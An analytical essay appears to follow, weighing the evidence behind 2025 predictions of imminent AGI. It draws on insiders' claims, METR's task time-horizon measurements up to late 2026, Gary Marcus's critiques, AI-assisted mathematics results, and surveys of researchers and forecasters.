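Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will arrive within three years. Suppose also that an insider is twice as likely to say "AGI is close" if it is close than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, hearing one such insider doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or about 33 percent.

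Four more insiders with separate evidence would double the odds four more times, from 1:2 to 8:1, raising the probability from 33 percent to about 89 percent. But if all five insiders are repeating one source, the last four add no evidence, and the reader's estimate should stay at 33 percent.

| Five people say that AGI is close | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence and doubles the odds | 8 to 1 | 89% |
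| The first doubles the odds and each of the others, who share much of the same evidence, raises them by a fifth | About 1 to 1 | 51% |
| All five repeat one source | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| All five would have said it whether or not it was true | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Klein's witnesses are probably only partly independent of one another. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic see different unreleased models, so their reports are partly separate. But outside observers of the labs get much of their information from the labs, and judging by their own explanations, Amodei and Buchanan relied on the same scaling laws.

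Klein's sample was also skewed, because many of his sources had called him. Someone at a lab who expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to call a columnist about it. Thousands of people work in the industry, so even if only one in twenty believed that AGI was two years away, Klein could still have heard it from many people. To learn anything from the calls, he would have needed to know how many people in similar jobs disagreed.

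Some people in the industry publicly disagreed. Marcus listed Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose comments suggested that simply training larger models with more computing power was bringing diminishing returns. He complained that Klein and Buchanan had discussed none of this. Nadella and Andreessen had as much money in AI as anyone Klein was hearing from.

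### Commercial interest and the record of past forecasts

The last row of the table roughly describes what Marcus suspects. He thinks AI companies need people to believe that AGI is imminent, because nothing else would justify their valuations, and that they have "fooled a lot of people in government" who lack technical training. If a company would make this forecast whether or not AGI was imminent, the forecast should hardly change anyone's mind.

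The second half of this theory fits Buchanan badly, because he had studied AI for years and formed his opinion as an academic, from published research. It could apply better to the senior officials he briefed, most of whom could not have checked a scaling curve themselves, though Sullivan at least sought out skeptics. The companies' interests also differ. Albergotti reported that Amodei had annoyed the Trump White House by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that Anthropic was lobbying against a federal ban on state AI laws while most of its competitors were courting the administration. Fear of AGI was hurting the company's standing in Washington. Albergotti also thought that a reputation for principle might help Anthropic recruit researchers, a benefit that may have outweighed the harm.

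Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had made a fuller case against trusting insiders in December 2024, before any of the columns. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had assured people for years that making models larger would keep improving them. Within weeks, many of them were talking about a new method, in which a model uses more computing power to think before it answers. The three researchers concluded from the speed of this switch that insiders were guessing like everyone else.

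They argued that insiders have little advantage in forecasting AI. Labs do have secrets, but so many companies are close to the front, and some publish so much, that insiders are at most a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Universities also have plenty of technical experts, and most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations that need little expertise anyway. Insiders do, however, have an incentive to say whatever suits the business.

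Their best example was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most prominent champion of scaling. He promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money for it, but by late 2024, when he was running a startup with far less capital, he told Reuters that the "age of scaling" was over. He may have been sincere both times, but each opinion suited the company he was with at the time. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called the essay the most insightful thing he had read about AI in a long time and singled out its "delightfully spicy" section on insiders.

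The argument about secrets has a gap. In December 2024 the main question was whether progress had stalled, and a researcher who had seen the next model could answer it, even with a lead of only two months. If the model showed that progress was continuing, the researcher would have had good reason to expect AGI sooner than the newspapers were suggesting, though still without knowing when it would arrive.

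Amodei's later statements give some support to Read's complaint that insiders had been saying such things for years. In February 2025 he said powerful AI was possibly a year or two away. In January 2026 he wrote, in an essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He also wrote in 2026 that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". The forecast becomes less convincing each time he repeats it with a later date, although his outer limit of 2030 has not yet been tested.

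Neither Read nor Narayanan and his co-authors had counted how often insiders were wrong. Narayanan and his co-authors relied mainly on the example of self-driving cars, which the industry had promised too early for most of a decade, and suggested that somebody collect prominent insiders' AI predictions over ten years. Without that count, nobody can tell how much to discount what insiders say. The skeptics also have past positions to defend. Marcus himself said that the abilities he found missing from AI in March 2025 were exactly the ones he had listed in his first book in 2001.

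### A convenient forecast

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, raised a different objection in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. He admitted that Klein had sources he lacked and that some of what they said surely rested on impressive laboratory results. But he doubted them because of "the sheer convenience of the proposal". In early 2025, he thought, the American government and NATO were collapsing, and he saw no realistic way to undo the damage. AGI would be a miracle arriving just when people needed one. He detected "a faint hint of desperation" in the insiders' remarks, as if AGI had to be coming soon because nothing else could rescue them.

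Karpf gave the example of a government that has driven away its air traffic controllers and can hope that machines will soon do the job. He also cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. Karpf traced this way of thinking to science fiction and venture capital, where people imagine a future first and then work out what must happen along the way. For example, if AGI will need enormous amounts of energy, somebody must be about to make fusion power work. An investor can reasonably bet on several such scenarios at once. But Karpf argued that scientific research does not progress on such a schedule, because solving one hard problem usually uncovers several more.

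Karpf is persuasive about Schmidt, and about Altman, who also expected breakthroughs in fusion to supply AI's energy. He is much less persuasive about Klein's witnesses from government. They described AGI mainly as another danger, one that could put lethal weapons in more hands and cause mass unemployment, so their forecast is unlikely to have come from a hope for rescue. The forecast could still be convenient for them because it made their own field the most important in the world, but that is true of many experts and is little help in judging when AGI will arrive.

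Suspicion about motives also cannot settle whether a forecast is true, because many welcome predictions come true. Karpf's point is best taken as a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's hopes. He used it mostly to argue that people should focus on present emergencies.

### Scientists outside the companies

Some of the most distinguished AI researchers were alarmed even though they had no financial stake in the technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the neural network research that modern AI is built on. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shifted much of his work to making it safe. Neither had a company's valuation to protect, and both could judge the technology for themselves. Their alarm is good evidence against the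 claim that the only people who took AGI seriously were those selling AI and the officials they had misled.

Hinton and Bengio's warnings are weaker support for Klein's date, because their main message was about danger, and a scientist can be frightened by machines that might arrive in fifteen years. They also had ties to the labs, since Sutskever had been Hinton's student. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the prize and the only one of the three with a corporate job, thought that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He said so while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending billions on them.

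Public results from December 2024 also supported some of what sounded to readers in March 2025 like insider gossip. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* reports that people who followed the field were shocked by its gains on some extremely hard technical tests. Most large news sites did not mention it, and the next day readers could find headlines in The New York Times, Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that progress was slowing. Narayanan and his colleagues had expected the new method to bring rapid gains in the short term, in the essay that Willison recommended the day before OpenAI's announcement.

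## Evidence from what the models could do

Klein drew on his own use of Deep Research as well as on the people who called him. He had asked it for a report on the tension between James Madison's constitutional system and today's polarised national parties, which it produced in minutes. In a passage that Read quotes, Klein told Buchanan that the report was "at least the median of what any of the teams I've worked with" could have produced in days.

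Klein had published a book on polarisation, so he would probably have noticed if the report were shallow. His story is decent evidence that by early 2025 an AI model could write a respectable survey of a much-discussed subject, which the ChatGPT of 2022 could not do.

A claim about the "median" covers many pieces of work, but Klein compared a single report with his memory of what his teams had done. He also knew which one the machine had written, and he had picked a subject with an enormous amount of good writing on the open web, which suits a tool that searches the web. A fair test would give the same dozen assignments to the tool and to a team, hide who wrote what, and pay somebody to check the facts.

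Checking the facts takes the most work. Arvind Narayanan, whom Read also quotes, thought people were repeating the mistake they had made with early chatbots, when fluent conversation hid how little the systems could do. He thought the "report" format now impressed them, and that they underestimated how hard it is to fact-check a ten-page paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report makes 100 factual claims and that each has a 98 percent chance of being right. The report will contain two errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 13 percent. The reader doesn't know which claims are wrong, so finding the errors means checking all 100, which takes up much of the time the report saved.

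Marcus relayed a far harsher verdict from Colin Fraser, who had tested o3, the model behind Deep Research, and said it "failed miserably" whenever he asked for something he could verify. Marcus admitted that Fraser had been trying to make it fail. Klein's and Fraser's examples are both hand-picked, so neither can be used to estimate an error rate. In a footnote, Read added that the AI in Klein's example was replacing people who worked for Klein, not Klein himself. Klein still had to choose the question and decide what to make of the answer.

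### What researchers had measured by March 2025

Much better evidence was available, starting with the reasoning models. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its first one, o1, solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for its older model GPT-4o. In December it reported that its newer model o3 fixed about 72 percent of a set of real bugs from open-source software projects, up from 49 percent for o1.

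These gains came largely from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The method works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, but much less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm. This difference explains much of what happened over the next two years.

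Exam scores were a poor guide to how well models could do real work, however. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* was published on 19 March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its researchers saw models outperform experts on most exam-style problems yet fail to reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. They suspected that the models struggled more with stringing steps together than with the knowledge needed for each step, so they measured how long a task a model could complete.

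The full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a nine-minute one is to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading program thirty times faster. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and collected more than 800 timed attempts. Its researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had none.

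Each model tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results, which amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster.

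GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. Over those six years the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The revised paper put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

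A model that succeeds half the time is not very dependable, and horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. By that ratio, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of roughly ten minutes of human work. A 50 percent horizon also doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

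The tasks were also tidier than most jobs, because they came with clear instructions and a computer could score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, though they improved at about the same rate on these as on the tidier ones. In a small trial on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the staff who maintained the code. Most of the people timed for METR's scale were also unfamiliar with their tasks, so an "hour" on that scale may be only a few minutes for someone who knows the job.

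Very little of this reached the columns. METR published its study too late for Klein and Roose to use, and Friedman, who wrote six days after it came out, took his dates from Roose and Mundie. This was a pity, because METR's data were the best support then available for expecting rapid progress, and METR included error bars and a frank account of what the models could not do.

### From fifty minutes to a working week

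The prediction from METR's trend can now be compared with a result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A horizon that started at 50 minutes and doubled every 207 days, the historical rate, would have doubled 2.7 times in that period, reaching a little under five and a half hours.

METR was less sure of the rate than its headline figure suggests. Its announcement gave a range of one to four doublings a year, and the paper found a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone.

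| Assumed rate of doubling | Doublings in 556 days | Predicted 50% horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year (METR's slow end) | 1.5 | 2.4 hours |
| Every 207 days (2019 to 2025) | 2.7 | 5.4 hours |
| Every 143 days (2024 models only) | 3.9 | 12 hours |
| Four times a year (METR's fast end) | 6.1 | 57 hours |

METR's newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is about seven times what the historical trend predicted and close to the fast end of METR's range. In March 2025 METR had expected models to manage week-long tasks in two to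 four years, but they did so in about a year and a half.

People at METR were surprised too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By 5 March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

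The 40-hour figure is uncertain, though. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly exhausted even an enlarged set. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long they would take people, so the table compares results from two different tests. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of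 2.3 in either direction.

In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth that METR saw up to early 2025 look less impressive, while the growth since then looks more impressive because progress didn't slow down on the harder tasks.

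None of this gives a date for AGI. METR pointed out that if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, its forecasts would move by only about two years, since ten is a little over three doublings. That is a fair defence of a forecast for the decade, but Klein put AGI two to three years away, and an error of two years is most of that time. Dating AGI would also require deciding what length of software task counts as AGI, which METR never tried to do.

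### Marcus's objections

Marcus replied to Klein on the assumption that Buchanan's definition of AGI was reasonable. By that definition he saw "almost zero chance" of AGI in the next two to three years. His argument hardly mentions trends. He listed what a general intelligence must be able to do reliably, and argued that language models still couldn't do it:

- Apply an abstract rule to new cases, however little they resemble the training examples.
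- Reason over abstractions without unpredictable errors.
- Keep track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating, that is, without making things up.
- Understand complicated grammar and meaning.

Marcus's strongest evidence for the first item was long multiplication. A study had asked o1-mini, a small reasoning model, to multiply numbers of various lengths, and the model failed on problems such as a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one. The rule for multiplying is the same at any length, so a system that had learned it would not fail on longer numbers. Marcus anticipated the reply that people make arithmetic errors too. He cared about arithmetic because it is a clean test of whether a model is generalising. Companies keep their training data secret, so when a model answers a question about law or history well, outsiders cannot tell whether it is generalising or repeating something.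 They can tell when it multiplies two random 20-digit numbers, because the answer is very unlikely to be in the training data.

This is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule, but a poor one of AGI as Buchanan defined it, because hardly anyone can multiply such numbers without pencil and paper. A model that can run code gets the answer right, as a person with a calculator does. Marcus also granted that o1 did better than GPT-4o on the same problems, but suspected it had received special training in mathematics.

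He cited a recent measurement that put the hallucination rate at 33 percent and added that rates vary a lot with the setting. He also mentioned Sora, OpenAI's video generator, whose videos sometimes show objects appearing or vanishing for no reason. In his view, AGI by 2028 would require solving all four problems at nearly the same time, when none had been solved after 25 years and half a trillion dollars. He thought it much more likely that some would be solved within three years and others would take longer.

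Marcus's other evidence was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five days before Klein's interview. News reports had described Orion, the project meant to become GPT-5, as late and disappointing, and OpenAI ended up selling it as GPT-4.5. Reviews were mixed and the model was very expensive to use. Marcus also mentioned xAI's Grok 3, which was fifteen times the size of Grok 2 and which he thought was generally considered a letdown. Neither model came up in the interview. Klein should have discussed them, because a listener who heard only about Deep Research would not have known that the industry's most expensive bet of the previous two years had gone badly.

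However, GPT-4.5 was weak evidence about progress as a whole. OpenAI had built it by the older method of making a model larger, and it did not reason step by step before answering. Reasoning models were improving by a different method at the time. Six weeks after Marcus wrote, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and METR measured its horizon at 110 minutes, clearly above the long-run trend. Marcus was right that making models larger was giving diminishing returns, but his near-zero estimate also depended on no other method making up for it.

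### GPT-5 and the second round

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In early September The New York Times, which had published the three columns in March, ran an essay by Marcus headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking". He wrote that the model had failed some simple mathematics questions, could not count reliably, and gave absurd answers to old riddles. It still hallucinated, though less often than earlier models. He concluded that progress from scaling had slowed, that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote", and that governments should rethink policies they had based on inflated expectations.

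Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered him almost line by line. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only a modest step up from o3. But he argued that o3 was just a few months old, and that GPT-5 should be compared with GPT-4, which it beat by a wide margin. He thought people had missed the size of the jump because OpenAI had released so many models in between.

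He also objected that the riddles GPT-5 failed were versions somebody had altered to trip it up, and that it answered the old ones easily. Users who asked for the old model back, he said, mostly missed its personality. And he thought GPT-5 could hardly show that scaling had failed, because it was evidently smaller than GPT-4.5. Marcus, answering another critic who had made the same point, said GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, the model he had compared it with. OpenAI had not published the size of either.

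The measurements support Mowshowitz on the trend. Extending METR's historical line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 87 minutes for August 2025, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* he calculated that they had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump.

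Marcus's and Mowshowitz's forecasts were closer than their quarrel suggests. When pressed on social media, Marcus said he might agree to 8 to 15 years (2033 to 2040). Mowshowitz would have said 2031 if asked for a single year, though not firmly. He thought Times readers would never have guessed from Marcus's essay that Marcus expected AGI so soon, and that AGI in 8 to 15 years was itself a reason for governments to prepare. Marcus had made much the same argument in December 2024, when he wanted work on a treaty to begin at once.

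### The disputed abilities in late 2026

Later results have weakened Marcus's first two objections the most. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. By July somebody working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. On 4 December OpenAI released six papers in which another internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré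 claim hinges on one sphere*, the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

No model could have copied these answers from its training data, because nobody knew them. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. It now seems fairly unimportant whether a language model can multiply two 20-digit numbers unaided.

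The same improvement appears on simpler tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, when it has to answer at once without writing out its reasoning, can solve problems that would take a person probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Earlier in 2026 the same researchers had expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. Astra did far better than earlier models at abstract puzzles and at looking up facts through a chain of links. It also improved on Sally-Anne problems, stories that require keeping track of what each character knows, which bears on Marcus's third item. These findings and Astra's results on the ARC Prize games make it very hard to maintain that these systems can handle only what resembles their training examples.

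Marcus also asked for reliability, and there he has a stronger case. A lab can let a model fail at a proof a thousand times and publish the attempt that passes the checker. Most work doesn't allow that, so METR's 80 percent horizons are a better guide to it than the 50 percent ones. Even an 80 percent success rate would be too low for most bookkeeping jobs. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95 percent with any confidence.

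Reliability was at least improving. Up to early 2025, the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon. In his answer to Marcus, Mowshowitz accepted that language models were not yet suited to work that requires near-perfect reliability, but pointed out that people aren't either.

Hallucination is harder to judge because rates depend heavily on the test. Marcus's standard was no hallucinations at all, which human experts don't meet either. Testers still find that the most capable models sometimes misunderstand complicated language. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had tried before could complete, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight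 to the wrong information.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

By late 2026 the disagreement had moved from Marcus's list to whether models had good judgment. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR's researchers graded new AI tests designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same article, METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the first result unless a test could meet the bar without being useful. If both results are right, models are improving at this kind of work too, from a low starting point.

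The unevenness matters a great deal for AGI because the quickest route to it would be AI that does AI research. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. But METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, even though it was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic could edit the text of the evaluation before METR signed off on it.

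Ramez Naam thinks the famous charts are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared METR-style projections with figures OpenAI and Google had released about how their own employees use AI. For 1 September 2026 he reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes of human work and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

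Those numbers are startling, and some of the gap is probably real, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of benchmark scores, not something METR measured. Naam also discusses a serious objection, that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests for ten-minute jobs were impossible, no system could reach 80 percent success on them. His figures are a good reason to distrust 40 hours as a description of office work, but they don't reliably show how inaccurate it is.

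METR's exercise in designing evaluations comes closest to a proper version of Klein's test, because professional evaluation designers graded the results. It also required something new, whereas Klein had asked for a survey of a subject that had already been written about extensively. Because METR's researchers are specialists, a model could fail to satisfy them and still be AGI by Buchanan's definition, which requires only what "a human" can do.

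Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on this kind of work.

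## Surveys of researchers and published forecasts

Klein could not know how many people in his callers' position disagreed with them, but surveys can measure this. Critics of the columns most often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society of AI researchers, conducted for a report on the state of its field. It came out on 7 March 2025, three days after Klein's interview.

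### What researchers said about scaling

AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes an AAAI project in which a panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people responded. According to AAAI (2025), 67 percent of them worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

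*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

Fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents chose their topics. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 responses. That is enough to rule out an even split, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been the most likely to answer.

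According to the AI Now Institute, the same report found that 84 percent of respondents called the neural networks behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature, confirms that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough and that "the vast majority said no". It gives no percentage, and the press reports that include the survey's 76 percent figure omit the 84 percent one. The direction of the result is well supported, but the exact number depends on AI Now's citation.

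Because of the word "alone", a researcher could also answer no and still expect a successor to ChatGPT to become AGI. Most respondents wanted a large share of symbolic AI, the older kind built from explicit rules and logic. But Scientific American's examples of combining it with neural networks include a language model that turns a question into Python code and has a computer run it. Chatbots with a coding tool do much the same.

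### A verdict on a method

Neither figure shows when researchers expect AGI. A researcher may think scaling will fail but expect AGI in 2029 by some other route, or think scaling will work but take until 2060. In March 2025 the labs were already taking another route with reasoning models, which they had been selling for six months. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether the training behind those models was a "current approach".

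The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that panel members still saw after considering the new method, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and no lasting memory of particular events. The skeptics did not want governments to ignore AGI, since 82 percent thought that any AGI built by a private company should be under public control.

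Some journalists overstated the finding. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed "current AI approaches" to large language models and added the phrase "dead end". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, made the article's best argument. He said that networks of this kind must be enormous to represent a concept even approximately, and that this leaves gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. The article also treated GPT-5's absence as a sign of trouble, but the model came out that August.

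Cade Metz reported on the survey in The New York Times in May, two months after the columns. In the extracts quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, he wrote that more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods used to build today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. AAAI had asked a slightly narrower question, about scaling up those methods.

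Metz used the result to support his argument that AGI needs at least one big idea nobody has had yet. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told him that current systems only predict the next word or pixel, and that this is very different from what people do. Metz accepted that the missing idea "could arrive tomorrow", but wrote that the industry would then need years to develop it. He thought claims of imminent AGI came from statistical extrapolation and wishful thinking.

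If nobody can say when the idea will come, there is good reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one. "Not any time soon" then depends entirely on development taking years after the idea arrives, and Metz's extracts offer no evidence that it would. OpenAI took three months to get from its first reasoning model to the much stronger o3. Metz's remark that machines typically repeat or enhance what they have seen looks much weaker given the mathematics of 2026. His point that benchmarks cover only a small part of what people can do has held up much better.

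### Surveys that asked for a year

The largest survey to ask researchers for dates was more than a year old when Klein spoke to Buchanan. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, conducted in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

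In one survey, researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar than Buchanan's "almost any cognitive task". Their averaged forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and they put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and they put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. That group's date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers could not explain the gap of about 70 years between the task and occupation dates, which is far wider than the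 gap between Klein and Marcus.

O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to survey researchers for forecasts of AGI, because doing so treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. In their own survey, they asked 4,260 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 5 percent named hype, but these answers don't indicate when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues had also warned that the respondents to their survey were experts in AI, not in forecasting.

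The answers to the mathematics questions show how far off such experts can be. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, but an AI-assisted proof of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, came after three. They had expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved a problem of that kind.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

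The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts every month, along with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

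The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 50 percent chance only in the late 2050s. These dates may lag behind the technology because the question asked when a majority would agree that it existed. The reception of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the lag could be long.

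Superforecasters had been far more doubtful before ChatGPT. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, they gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, and about a 20 percent chance that he would say so by 2050.

The 2026 panel gave Klein much more support on AI's importance than on its timing. The experts answered a question close to his second claim, that AI would be the thing that mattered about the period, using Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 70 percent that it would be at least as important as electricity.

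Experts on the LEAP panel estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. For "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding new cancer cures, the average estimate was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the project, reported this as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress, and the result has been widely repeated. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal disputed that reading. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to vote "rapid", so the figure is not the probability of rapid progress.

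### Who has forecast well so far

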